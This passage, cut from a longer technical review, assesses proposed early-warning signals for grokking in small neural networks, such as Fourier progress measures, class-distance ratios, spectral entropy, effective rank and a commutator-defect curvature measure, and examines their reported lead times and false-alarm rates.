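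A falling norm didn't reliably indicate better features either. In two versions of a larger network that differed only in their normalisation layers, the squared norm fell by 66% and 67%, but on images without borders, one reached 78.1% accuracy and the other 50.5%. Truong and Truong ran only one seed of each, but the accuracy gap is large.

The separation score is hard to use for forecasting because it doesn't rank the tasks consistently. Four of the six predictions held on a dataset of faces with a score of −0.11, but only two held on a dataset of birds with a score of about 0. The theory is also inconsistent about which solution has the larger norm. The main argument only works if the shortcut does, but in two later passages the shortcut has the smaller norm, in which case weight decay would favour it.

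Even with a better version of the score, an experimenter could not check it early enough to use it on a new task. Checking whether the norm separates shortcuts from real solutions requires examples of both, and early in the first training run only the shortcut is available.

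## Representation quality and Fourier structure as predictors

Unlike the weight norm, some signals measure how much useful structure has formed inside a network. Using them to predict the delay assumes that the delay is the time the network needs to build a good representation, meaning the internal values that encode its inputs. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), for example, divides the network into an encoder, which improves slowly, and a readout, which turns the encoder's output into answers and soon fits the training set. In this account, grokking happens when the encoder catches up with the readout.

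### Counting parallelograms

*Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) defines a measure of structure for a toy network that learns plain addition. The network has an embedding vector E_i for each number i. To compute i + j, it adds E_i and E_j and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer.

If E_5 + E_9 = E_6 + E_8, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8, so if it learned 6 + 8 in training, it also gets 5 + 9 right. Four embeddings with this property form a parallelogram. The representation quality index (RQI) is the number of parallelograms the embeddings form, divided by the number they would form if evenly spaced along a line.

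With the numbers 0 to 3, three parallelograms are possible:

- E_0 + E_2 = E_1 + E_1
- E_0 + E_3 = E_1 + E_2
- E_1 + E_3 = E_2 + E_2

If each embedding is a single number, the index works out as follows:

| Embeddings of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Equations that hold | RQI |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | all three | 1 |
| 0, 1, 3, 4 | the second (both sides are 4) | 1/3 |
| 0, 1, 3, 7 | none | 0 |

If a network embeds the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 0, 1, 3 and 4, then learning 1 + 2 also lets it answer 0 + 3 correctly, but learning 1 + 1 doesn't help it with 0 + 2.

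Any two of the three equations imply the third. A network that fits 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 by forming the first two parallelograms therefore also forms the third. If its training set also contains 2 + 2, it can answer 1 + 3, even though 2 + 2 is the only training example with the answer 4.

### Predicting the time from the training set

Liu and colleagues also proposed a theory of how fast the parallelograms form. It leaves out the decoder and assumes that training reduces this quantity:

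ℓ = Σ |E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|² / (N · Σ |E_k|²)

The first sum runs over the N parallelograms for which both questions are in the training set. Deviations from even spacing then shrink exponentially, and the slowest one to shrink determines the total time. If it shrinks at rate g, it falls by a factor of e every 1/(gη) steps. In an example with one-dimensional embeddings, the embeddings became evenly spaced after about 3/(gη) steps.

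The rate g depends only on which questions are in the training set, so an experimenter could calculate it before the first update. Unlike a formula based on hyperparameters alone, it would differ between seeds that draw different training sets.

More data generally increases g and so shortens the delay. With too little data, the equations don't determine all the embeddings, g is zero, and the theory predicts that the network never generalises. For addition of the numbers 0 to 9, the threshold was about 40% of the 55 possible sums, and trained networks showed a similar threshold. That percentage doesn't apply to larger addition tables, since networks learn addition mod 113 from 30% of the table.

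Liu and colleagues describe the match between predicted and actual times as qualitative. They measured the time until the RQI exceeded 0.95, rather than the time until held-out accuracy was high. Their formula does not include weight decay.

The RQI is hard to use outside the toy network. If the embeddings are evenly spaced in one coordinate and random in the others, the index is close to zero, but the network can still generalise by ignoring the random ones. In modular addition, the embeddings tend to lie on a circle, so two pairs with the same sum usually give vectors of different lengths and don't form a parallelogram. When Liu and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a transformer trained on addition mod 53, they saw no structure early on, and the circle appeared together with perfect held-out accuracy.

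### How a network adds with waves

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the circle is for. On a 12-hour clock, one can add 9 and 5 by turning the hand 9/12 of a full circle and then another 5/12, which leaves it at 2. Their transformer does something similar for addition mod 113, at several speeds of rotation at once. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/p:

1. The embeddings represent a and b by cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
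2. The middle layers combine them into cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and likewise for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output layer computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is the correct answer.
4. The network adds up these values over all its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

A single frequency would separate neighbouring answers poorly. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer off by one scores 0.998. The network in the main experiment used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and an answer off by one scores about −2.

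A weighted sum of these five waves explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used the five key frequencies to define two progress measures:

- The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies from the network's scores. It falls as the Fourier solution becomes accurate.
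- The excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. A memorising solution spreads over many frequencies, so the removal hardly affects it. As the network comes to rely on the Fourier solution, the excluded loss rises.

The two measures split the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
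| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The excluded loss started to rise about 8,000 epochs before the held-out loss dropped. But the experimenters could plot the excluded loss only after the run, because they identified the key frequencies from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

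*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network's random initial weights determine which frequencies it adopts, so a forecaster could not rely on frequencies from an earlier run. Even with the right frequencies, the forecaster would need to know how far the excluded loss must rise before the network generalises, and Nanda and colleagues write that they have no such threshold.

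They also tracked the Gini coefficient, which measures how unevenly the weights are spread over the frequencies. Computing it requires knowing that the solution consists of waves, but not which ones. But it rose sharply only in the cleanup phase, when the held-out loss was already dropping.

### Does the structure determine the delay?

Structure could form before generalisation without determining when generalisation comes. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, tested this by pushing a one-layer transformer towards different structures as it learned addition mod 97 from 30% of the table. An extra loss term pulled together the internal representations of certain training examples. Howe varied which examples were pulled together and capped each run at 50,000 epochs.

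| Examples pulled together | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 |
| those with the same a + b | 22 of 30 |
| those with the same a − b | 14 of 15 |
| random groups | 0 of 20 |
| none, but with the weight norm copied from a + b runs | 0 of 15 |

Grouping by a − b is wrong for this task, but it needs the same sine and cosine waves as addition, which may be why it didn't prevent generalisation. Random groups can only be memorised. Howe concludes that the delay is the time the network needs to form the right structure.

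The experiment shows that forcing the wrong structure on a network can block generalisation for a long time. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training. If forming the structure were the only obstacle, grouping by a + b should reliably speed up grokking, but eight of those 30 runs failed to generalise in time, which never happened in ordinary training. The fastest of the 30 took 2,000 epochs, compared with 5,500 for ordinary training with the same seed.

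Howe attributes the failures to a side effect of the extra term, which at least doubled the weight norm. With the norm held at 45, all ten runs generalised, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times. But a lower norm speeds up grokking on its own, and every run in that comparison also had the a + b grouping, so it is unclear how much the grouping contributed.

Howe also monitored two signals that don't require knowing the key frequencies in advance. The first is the share of the embedding's power in its eight strongest frequencies at that epoch. The second is the cosine gap, which compares how similar the representations of held-out examples are when the examples have the same answer and when they have different answers. In all 51 runs that generalised, the share exceeded 0.45 or the gap exceeded 0.05 before generalisation.

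We can learn little about forecasting from this, because Howe doesn't report how many of the 44 other runs also crossed one of these low thresholds. No run reached a frequency share of 0.8 without generalising, so an alarm at that level would have had no false positives. But it might come too late to be useful, and Howe gives no lead times for it. In a separate study, covered in a later section, Howe scores forecasts from similar probes.

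### Circuit synchronisation

The 2026 paper *Circuit synchronization precedes generalization* proposed that a network's hidden units settle on a common frequency well before grokking, and that this was the earliest available predictor of the Fourier solution. Truong (2026) records in *At-Grok Is Not Converged* that the reported leads on modular addition were about 500 to 3,000 steps, with a mean of about 1,700.

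Sivasankar has since replaced that paper with *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis* (2026), withdrawing the original causal and predictive claims. Sivasankar explains that the original significance test was faulty and that the supposed causal test changed the weight decay after synchronisation but never manipulated synchronisation itself.

The revised measure works as follows:

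1. For each hidden unit, average its activation over all questions with the same answer.
2. Split the resulting curve into waves and find the strongest one.
3. Take the share s of units that have the most popular wave in common, and correct it for chance: (s − 1/R) / (1 − 1/R), where R is the number of possible waves.

The measure is 1 if all units agree. For multiplication mod 97, R is 48, so the alarm threshold of 0.5 is reached when about 51% of the units agree. Sivasankar required the measure to stay above the threshold for 500 steps.

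The measure depends on the order in which the answers are listed in step 2. For multiplication, the right order is by powers of a suitable number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. When Sivasankar ordered the answers by powers, the measure crossed the threshold before grokking in 59 of 60 networks trained on multiplication. It rarely did so with the answers in numerical order. A flat signal can therefore mean that the experimenter has chosen the wrong order, and nobody knows the right order for a new task.

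Sivasankar trained 20 seeds on each of nine tasks. On multiplication, synchronisation came before grokking by a mean of 1,960 steps for p = 59, 1,237 for p = 97 and 405 for p = 113. Memorisation also came before grokking in all 179 runs that generalised, and on every task its mean lead was larger than synchronisation's. A positive lead alone is weak evidence, because anything that changes while the network fits its training set will have one.

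The time of synchronisation also hardly predicted T_grok, with a rank correlation of only 0.18 across seeds. In eight of the nine tasks, the time from synchronisation to grokking varied more between seeds than T_grok did. For multiplication mod 97, its standard deviation was 1,110 steps, compared with 549 for T_grok. An experimenter would therefore do better to predict the average T_grok of earlier seeds than to use the time of synchronisation.

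This may be because generalisation also requires weight decay to remove the memorising solution, and this measure does not track that removal. The false-alarm rate is unknown, since only one of the 180 runs failed to generalise.

### Distances between classes

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a signal that does not require knowing the form of the solution. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) treats each possible answer as a class and compares the representations of held-out examples just before the output layer:

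ILDR = mean squared distance between class centres / mean squared distance of examples from their own class centre

Suppose two classes have two examples each, and each representation is a single number. If class A is at 0 and 10 and class B is at 2 and 12, the centres are 5 and 7, and the ratio of the squared distance between centres to the variance within each class is 4/25 = 0.16. If A is at 0 and 2 and B is at 10 and 12, the centres are 1 and 11 and the ratio is 100/1 = 100. The output layer can separate the classes much more easily in the second case.

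Golwala records the ratio at step 3,000 and raises an alarm when it reaches 2.5 times that value. On multiplication mod 97, the alarm preceded 95% held-out accuracy by 500 to 1,300 steps (mean 950) in all eight seeds. T_grok averaged 5,100 steps, so the alarm typically came about 80% of the way to grokking.

Unlike synchronisation, this alarm contains information about individual seeds. If we predict each seed's T_grok by adding the mean lead of the other seven seeds to its alarm time, the average error is about 240 steps. Using the mean T_grok of the other seven as the prediction gives an average error of 400 steps.

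However, the network may already have started to generalise when the alarm comes. In another experiment with five seeds, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the alarm was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, compared with about 1% for guessing. The seed at 32% took another 1,000 steps to reach 95%. Much of the lead time therefore seems to come from the high threshold that defines T_grok, and an alarm set at, say, 5% held-out accuracy might have come almost as early. Golwala doesn't report how ILDR compares with held-out accuracy or loss as an alarm.

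The lead varied widely in other settings, which Golwala mostly tested with one seed each:

| Setting | T_grok | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication mod 97, 20% of the table | 15,800 | 3,400 |
| The same, 30% | 3,800 | 500 |
| The same, 40% | 3,000 | −500 |
| The same, 50% | 3,100 | 0 |
| Division mod 97, 30% | 9,100 | 2,900 |
| Permutations of five objects | 20,200 | 14,800 |

Golwala attributes the missing lead at 40% and 50% to the abundance of data. But the experiment's design alone would prevent a useful lead, because both networks generalised at about step 3,000, when monitoring began.

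The lead on permutations is much more impressive, but in that run an alarm based on a 25% fall in the weight norm also came 12,600 steps before grokking. On multiplication, the same norm alarm always came after grokking, by an average of 450 steps. The model generalised in every run used to measure ILDR's lead, so those runs can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

Golwala also cut the weight decay to a tenth of its value when the alarm came, which raised the mean T_grok from about 5,600 steps to 16,300. Golwala takes this as a sign that ILDR tracks a condition for generalisation. But weaker weight decay slows grokking anyway, and the experiment did not test the same cut at other times.

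### Signals that need no labels

A forecaster who has no held-out answers can still look at the network's activations. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, measured synergy, the information that a group of neurons carries jointly but not individually. Their measure, the O-information, is

Ω = (n − 2) H(Z) + Σ [H(Z_j) − H(Z without Z_j)]

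Here Z is a set of n variables and H is the entropy, or uncertainty, in bits. A positive Ω means redundancy. For example, if three variables are copies of one random bit, Ω is 1 + 0 = 1. A negative Ω means synergy. If the first two variables are independent random bits and the third shows whether they differ, no single variable helps predict another, but any two determine the third. Then Ω is 2 + 3 × (1 − 2) = −1.

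Clauw and colleagues trained a perceptron on addition mod 97, sorted its 250 hidden neurons into ten clusters and searched for the combination of clusters with the most synergy. Synergy peaked early and the network later grokked when weight decay was 0.1 or 2, while at 10 or 50 synergy was lower and the network did not grok.

This comparison is a very easy test. At the learning rate of 0.03 that Clauw and colleagues used, a weight decay of 10 removes 30% of every weight at each step, and one of 50 reverses the sign of every weight and halves it. Such networks probably can hardly fit the training set, so training accuracy would reveal the problem without measuring synergy. Clauw and colleagues used five seeds per setting and write that their hypothesis needs more models and statistical tests.

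In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) suggest counting inactive neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative, and weight decay can make more neurons inactive. They trained a perceptron on half of the addition table mod 53, and the number of inactive neurons fell quickly during memorisation.

Salah and Yevick give conflicting accounts of what the number does next. They write in their results that it rises and that this rise could predict grokking, but in their abstract and conclusion that it falls as the network generalises. They give no alarm threshold or lead times, so neither account amounts to a forecast.

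They describe two other signals. The first is stripes in a chart of embedding similarities. The stripes appeared at about epoch 300, when the network had memorised its training set, and became clearer at epoch 450, when held-out accuracy began to rise. The second is how much held-out accuracy varies when they randomly switch off 30% of the neurons. This variation grew only at the onset of generalisation, and measuring it requires held-out answers. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) describes similar timing for the distance between neighbouring representations, which stayed stable for a long time and then changed quickly near the onset.

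### Comparison with the held-out loss

Anyone who has the held-out answers can watch the held-out loss, which only requires running those examples through the network. The loss can fall before accuracy rises, because it also reflects small increases in the probability of the correct answer. A signal that uses held-out answers is therefore worth computing only if it changes earlier than the held-out loss.

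| Signal | Prior knowledge of the solution | Held-out answers | Earlier than the held-out loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQI | additive structure | needed | not tested |
| Excluded loss | key frequencies | not needed | yes, by about 8,000 epochs on addition |
| Restricted loss | key frequencies | not necessarily needed | yes, but the lead depends on the task |
| Share of the strongest frequencies | that it consists of waves | not needed | not tested |
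| Cosine gap | none | needed | not tested |
| Synchronisation | correct order of the answers | needed | not tested |
| ILDR | none | needed | not tested |
| Synergy | none | not needed | not tested |
| Inactive neurons | none | not needed | not tested |

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, compared the restricted loss with the held-out loss on a simpler task, deciding whether two numbers are both even or both odd. The restricted loss, adapted to this task, began to fall only about 50 epochs before the held-out loss, although the plateau lasted thousands of epochs. The weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at memorisation throughout the plateau, so it provided no early signal. The restricted loss's long lead on modular addition is therefore not a general property of grokking, even when the experimenter knows the solution.

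Spectral entropy, synergy and inactive neurons can all be measured without held-out answers or knowledge of the solution. Of the three, spectral entropy is the most closely linked to Fourier structure. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an average correlation of −0.82 between spectral entropy and Fourier structure before grokking.

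## Spectral entropy and rank: signals that lead and signals that lag

Spectral entropy measures how evenly a network uses the directions available to it, and effective rank expresses this as a number of directions. Both tend to fall around the time a network generalises, because the generalising solution for modular addition needs only a few sine and cosine waves. A forecaster needs the fall to come well before generalisation, but researchers have reported it before, during and after generalisation.

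### Computing entropy and effective rank

A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its singular values. A matrix with one large singular value and many tiny ones mostly uses a single direction. For a network's activations, researchers instead use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which records how the values in a layer vary together across examples. Each eigenvalue gives the variance in one of the main directions.

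Both measures start from a list of d such numbers, s₁ to s_d. Dividing each number by the total gives its share, p_k = s_k / Σ s_j. Then:

- the entropy is H = −Σ p_k log p_k
- the normalised spectral entropy is H / log d, which lies between 0 and 1
- the effective rank is e^H, which lies between 1 and d

| Spectrum | Shares | Normalised entropy | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 1 | 4 |
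| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.68 | 2.6 |

Some researchers square the singular values first, which gives the large ones more weight. The second spectrum then becomes 49, 1, 1, 1, and its effective rank drops from 2.6 to 1.3. Effective ranks from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers used the same definition.

### Forecasting from the entropy of activations

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* studies a one-layer transformer trained on 20% of the table for addition mod 97. At regular intervals, the researchers ran the same 512 training examples through the network, recorded the 128 values that feed the output layer, and calculated the normalised entropy of their covariance matrix. Over ten seeds, the entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start to an average of 0.609 at T_grok, the step when held-out accuracy reached 99%. T_grok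 averaged 14,360 steps. Over the same period, the effective rank fell from about 44 to about 19, out of a maximum of 128.

The team treats 0.609 as a critical threshold and predicts the remaining time from the distance to it:

T_grok − t ≈ 245,000 · (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65

Here t is the current step and H̃ is the current normalised entropy. An entropy of 0.70 gives about 4,700 more steps, and 0.65 gives about 1,300.

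The paper reports that the threshold varies by less than 3% between seeds, but the entropy at T_grok ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across the ten seeds, and in a repeat with five seeds its coefficient of variation was about 6%. Small differences matter because the formula predicts the remaining steps using only the gap between the entropy and the threshold. At an entropy of 0.70, a threshold of 0.584 gives about 7,000 remaining steps and one of 0.654 gives about 1,500.

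The team also tested the threshold on the same runs they used to set it, since 0.609 is the average entropy at T_grok in those ten seeds. They report that the entropy crossed it before generalisation in every run, but this can't be right if the entropy falls steadily, as they also report, because a seed with an entropy of 0.654 at T_grok reaches 0.609 only later. Their average lead of 1,020 steps seems to come from a different rule, which raises an alarm when the entropy has fallen by more than 0.05 over five measurements. That alarm came before T_grok in all ten seeds, but only by about 7% of the run.

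The abstract gives the formula's forecast error as 4.1%. In a stricter test, the team fitted the formula to nine seeds at a time and predicted the tenth, with a mean error of 3.2%. Both errors are for forecasts made at the last measurement before T_grok. At that point, using the current step as the forecast would be off by at most 200 steps, or about 1.4%.

Over the whole plateau, the errors were much larger, with a standard deviation of about 3,000 steps and a median of 21%. The team recommends an interval of ±6,000 steps around each forecast. Their confidence interval for the mean T_grok implies that T_grok varied by about 4,000 steps between seeds, so the formula is probably only modestly better than using the average T_grok of the other seeds as the forecast. Entropy predicted the remaining time much better than weight norm or training accuracy did, but the team did not compare it with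 that average.

They also report a mean advance warning of 12,370 steps, measured from the first forecast within 20% of the true value until T_grok. An experimenter can't identify that forecast during the run. At the starting entropy of 0.78, the formula gives about 13,300 steps, close to the average T_grok, so a very early forecast can look accurate without containing any information about the particular run.

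To test whether the fall in entropy causes generalisation, the team blended 10% of another example's activations into each example before the output layer, which keeps the activations spread out. This delayed generalisation by about 5,000 steps on average (p = 0.044). When they also forced the weight norm to follow its usual course, the delay grew to about 8,300 steps, and two of 30 seeds did not generalise within 50,000 steps. The team acknowledges that mixing may slow training in other ways. They also report that all ten networks in the first version of the experiment generalised even though mixing kept the entropy above 0.609, which counts against a fixed threshold.

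The threshold gave a false alarm on a multilayer perceptron trained on addition mod 41. The entropy fell to 0.15, but held-out accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. On permutations of five objects, the transformer's entropy averaged 0.655 at T_grok, so an alarm set at the 0.609 threshold would usually come too late. The rule based on a rapid fall in entropy gave advance warning in only five of the ten seeds on that task. The team recommends recalibrating the threshold on three to five finished runs of each new task, so the method can't forecast a task's first run.

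### Rank keeps falling after generalisation

Truong, who also worked on the entropy paper, later examined how the rank changes after T_grok, defined here as the time when held-out accuracy reaches 90%. In the main experiments, Truong trained perceptrons on addition or multiplication mod 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the weight norm at fixed multiples of the critical norm. Truong tracked the effective rank of the embedding matrix, computed from its squared singular values.

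The rank kept falling long after the networks had generalised. Truong considers the compression complete when the rank has fallen 90% of the way from its value at T_grok to its final value. Reaching that point took a median of 18,000 steps after T_grok for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as T_grok itself. With cut-offs of 80% and 95%, the lag ranged from 10,500 to 25,500 steps.

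Measuring the rank at T_grok therefore overestimates the final rank, by a factor of 3 to 5 in the perceptron and 1.3 to 1.5 in a transformer. Runs with similar ranks at T_grok can also have very different final ranks. On addition, networks held at 1.00 and 1.05 times the critical norm had ranks of 46 and 48 at T_grok, but 42 and 12 after long training.

The lag is partly a result of Truong's definition, which dates the end of a gradual fall and does not allow it to come before T_grok. A forecaster learns more from the share of the total fall that is complete by T_grok:

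(initial rank − rank at T_grok) / (initial rank − final rank)

Truong measured this share in runs with ordinary weight decay. It was 0.66 in the perceptron, 0.87 in a transformer without LayerNorm and 0.25 in the same transformer with LayerNorm. If the rank fell from 50 to 5, it would be about 11 at T_grok in the transformer without LayerNorm and about 39 in the one with it. LayerNorm therefore seems to postpone most of the fall until after generalisation, although the experiment used few seeds.

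Truong does not know why. LayerNorm makes the network insensitive to the size of each embedding vector, but that does not explain the effect, because another normalisation with the same property left the share at 0.90.

The final rank is also hard to determine. In some perceptrons with weak weight decay, the rank settled at about 22 after generalisation, then dropped to about 4 much later. An experimenter who stopped training at the first plateau would have mistaken 22 for the final rank.

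### Do the findings conflict?

Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, found that the sudden drop in held-out loss coincided with the onset of low rank. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the modular addition table and plotted the entropy of each weight matrix's unsquared singular values. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same coincidence in image classification.

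Truong's audit is compatible with this finding, although Truong presents the audit as a correction. Yunis and colleagues compared the timing of generalisation with the start of the fall in rank, while Truong compared it with the end. The rank can start to fall as the network generalises and take another 10,000 steps to settle.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, timed the fall more closely in 29 one-layer transformers without LayerNorm, all trained on addition mod 97. They measured the input matrix of the transformer's feedforward block, and its rank fell in two stages:

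1. By step 4,000, weight decay had shrunk the random initial weights to 2% of their size. This alone reduced the rank to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network later generalised.
2. A second drop began about 1,900 steps before T_grok (95% held-out accuracy), when held-out accuracy was already 34% on average. The drop was steepest about 900 steps after T_grok.

On a plot of all 25,000 steps, a 900-step gap takes up less than 4% of the horizontal axis, so the steepest part of the drop would appear to coincide with generalisation.

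The share of the drop that comes before T_grok also depends on where we start measuring. Only 37% of the second drop came before T_grok, but including the first stage raises the share to about 70%, much closer to Truong's 0.87 for a similar transformer. Much of an early fall in rank may therefore reflect the disappearance of the initial weights, which does not predict whether the network will generalise.

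The next table compares how much of the fall came before T_grok in each experiment.

| Source | Network | Quantity | Share of the fall before T_grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* | transformer | entropy of activations | about 80% of the fall observed |
| Truong | transformer without LayerNorm | rank of embedding | 87% |
| Truong | transformer with LayerNorm | rank of embedding | 25% |
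| Truong | perceptron | rank of embedding | 66% |
| Mehendale and Chopra | transformer without LayerNorm | rank of feedforward input matrix, after step 4,000 | 37% |
| Mehendale and Chopra | perceptron | rank of first layer | about 1% |

The figure of 80% is probably too high. Judging by the number of measurements in the entropy paper, each run ended only about 1,100 steps after T_grok. In that time, the entropy fell by another 0.039, roughly three times as fast as its average rate before T_grok. Longer runs might have shown a much larger fall after generalisation. Truong also found that the rank of a transformer's activations was still above its final value at T_grok, so the difference between activations and weights does not explain everything.

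### Why a close match is not a forecast

Across the 29 transformers studied by Mehendale and Chopra, T_grok ranged from 6,500 to 21,000 steps and had a correlation of 0.99 with the time of the steepest fall in rank. Despite this correlation, the steepest fall comes too late to forecast grokking, because it occurs about 900 steps after the network has generalised. In the perceptron, the rank began to fall only about 6,400 steps after T_grok.

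Forcing the rank down early did not make the transformers generalise sooner either. Mehendale and Chopra limited the rank of the feedforward input matrix to 32, 24 or 16 from the start, all above the 13 or so directions that the final solution needs. The mean T_grok was no lower than in a control with the same structure but no limit. Limiting the embedding's rank stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising within the budget. They conclude that low rank is a sign of grokking and not its cause.

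A signal that changes early can be useless if it also changes in runs that fail to generalise. Mehendale and Chopra tested a measure of how closely the network's weights resemble single waves. It rose before T_grok in nearly every transformer that generalised, but it also rose in all seven that did not, and in all five perceptrons trained on shuffled answers. Circuit synchronisation also comes before generalisation, but its false-alarm rate is unknown. Howe abandoned a label-free spectral indicator after it failed a confirmation test.

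After step 4,000, rank fell by only 15–23% in the seven failed transformers, compared with about 60% in the successful ones. But this difference appeared mostly during generalisation, so it is more useful for distinguishing finished runs than for forecasting unfinished ones.

### Trading false alarms against lead time

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, reported false alarms and lead times together. Their signal does not measure low rank. It looks for periods in which the network's confidence in its answers changes irregularly:

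1. Every two steps, record the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer for each of 100 fixed training examples.
2. Summarise the 100 values by 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.
3. In each window of 500 steps, fit a linear rule that describes how the percentiles develop from one measurement to the next.
4. Calculate the residual, which is the size of the rule's errors relative to the size of the data: √(Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x‖²). Here x contains several successive sets of percentiles and x̂ is the rule's reconstruction of them.
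5. Raise an alarm when the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows.

A residual of 0.01 means the rule describes the window almost perfectly, and one of 0.7 means the errors are nearly as large as the data. The method needs no held-out answers.

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 40% of the table for addition mod 97, for up to 6,000 steps. They tested the alarm on five runs that grokked and 12 that did not, and also tried single-window rules with different thresholds:

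| Alarm rule | Alarms before T_grok | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 times the baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| above 10 times, in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| above 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not reported |

A lead of 1,068 steps is useful when T_grok averages about 3,400, but the rule that achieved it also raised false alarms on half of the runs that did not grok. With a higher threshold, the rule raised fewer false alarms but missed most of the runs that did grok.

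All of these figures are uncertain because there were so few runs. The 95% interval for the main rule's false-alarm rate is 21% to 79%, and the interval for its median lead is 142 to 2,426 steps. The same rule raised no alarms on a second group of 16 runs with different seeds, although five of those runs grokked.

The 12 unsuccessful runs are also censored, and Wang and colleagues note that some seeds without weight decay generalised only after more than 500,000 steps.

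The residual may not add much to what the experimenter already knows. The number of runs at each setting suggests that the five successful runs all had λ = 1 and the 12 others had λ = 0.5 or less, so weight decay alone would have separated the two groups perfectly before training began. In a related comparison over 22 runs, Wang and colleagues scored each run by the highest value a signal reached, then paired each run that grokked with each run that did not. The run that grokked had the higher score in 98% of pairs for the weight norm and 41% for the residual, where guessing would give 50%. The norm was less useful for timing. In a separate test, it raised no alarms, while the residual gave advance warning in three of four successful runs.

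At λ = 1, the residual peaked at about step 4,400 on average, roughly 1,000 steps after T_grok, so only its initial rise can serve as an early warning. Runs without weight decay peaked even higher but did not generalise within the budget, so Wang and colleagues compare each run with its own baseline.

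## Curvature signals from the order of gradient updates

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures the loss landscape around the current weights, whereas most of the signals described so far come from a network's weights, activations or outputs. Oscillations of the training loss also depend on the landscape's curvature, but only along the path that training takes. Xu's measure, the commutator defect, tests whether the order of two updates matters. Computing it requires no held-out answers or knowledge of the solution.

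### Computing the commutator defect

Let θ be the current weights, and let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the loss on two random minibatches, A and B. The measurement has three steps:

1. From θ, take a small step on A and then one on B, which leads to θ_AB.
2. Go back to θ and take the steps in the opposite order, which leads to θ_BA.
3. Divide the distance between the two end points by the lengths of both steps:

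D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ · ‖ηg_B‖)

These are plain gradient steps without weight decay, and Xu always uses η = 0.001 for them, whatever the learning rate of the run.

The next table shows this calculation for a loss with two parameters, x and y. Each example starts at (1, 1) and uses η = 0.1.

| Loss on A | Loss on B | A, then B | B, then A | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 | y²/2 | (0.90, 0.90) | (0.90, 0.90) | 0 |
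| x²/2 | (x + y)²/2 | (0.71, 0.81) | (0.72, 0.80) | 0.5 |
| (x² + y²)/2 | ((x − 2)² + y²)/2 | (1.01, 0.81) | (0.99, 0.81) | 1 |

In the first example, a step on A changes only x, and the gradient of B depends only on y, so neither step affects the other. In the second, a step on A lowers x and so weakens the gradient of B. In general, for small steps,

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians, the matrices that describe the curvature of each loss. The gap vanishes when H_B g_A = H_A g_B. Equal Hessians are not enough, as the third example shows. Its two losses have the same curvature but different minima, so their gradients differ.

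D measures curvature relative to the gradients because of the division in step 3. If the second example starts at (0.1, 0.1), the curvature is the same but the gradients are ten times smaller, and D rises from 0.5 to 5. Xu interprets a rising defect as growing curvature, but gradients shrink once a network has fitted its training set, which could explain part of the rise. In a real network the curvature may shrink too, so an experimenter would have to record the gradient norms to separate the two effects.

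Each measurement takes four gradient computations, while an ordinary training step takes one. In later experiments on SCAN and Dyck, Xu used the median of five measurements every 100 to 500 steps, which added 4–20% to the number of gradient computations.

Xu dates the onset of the rise, which serves as the alarm, to the first step at which the median defect exceeds both

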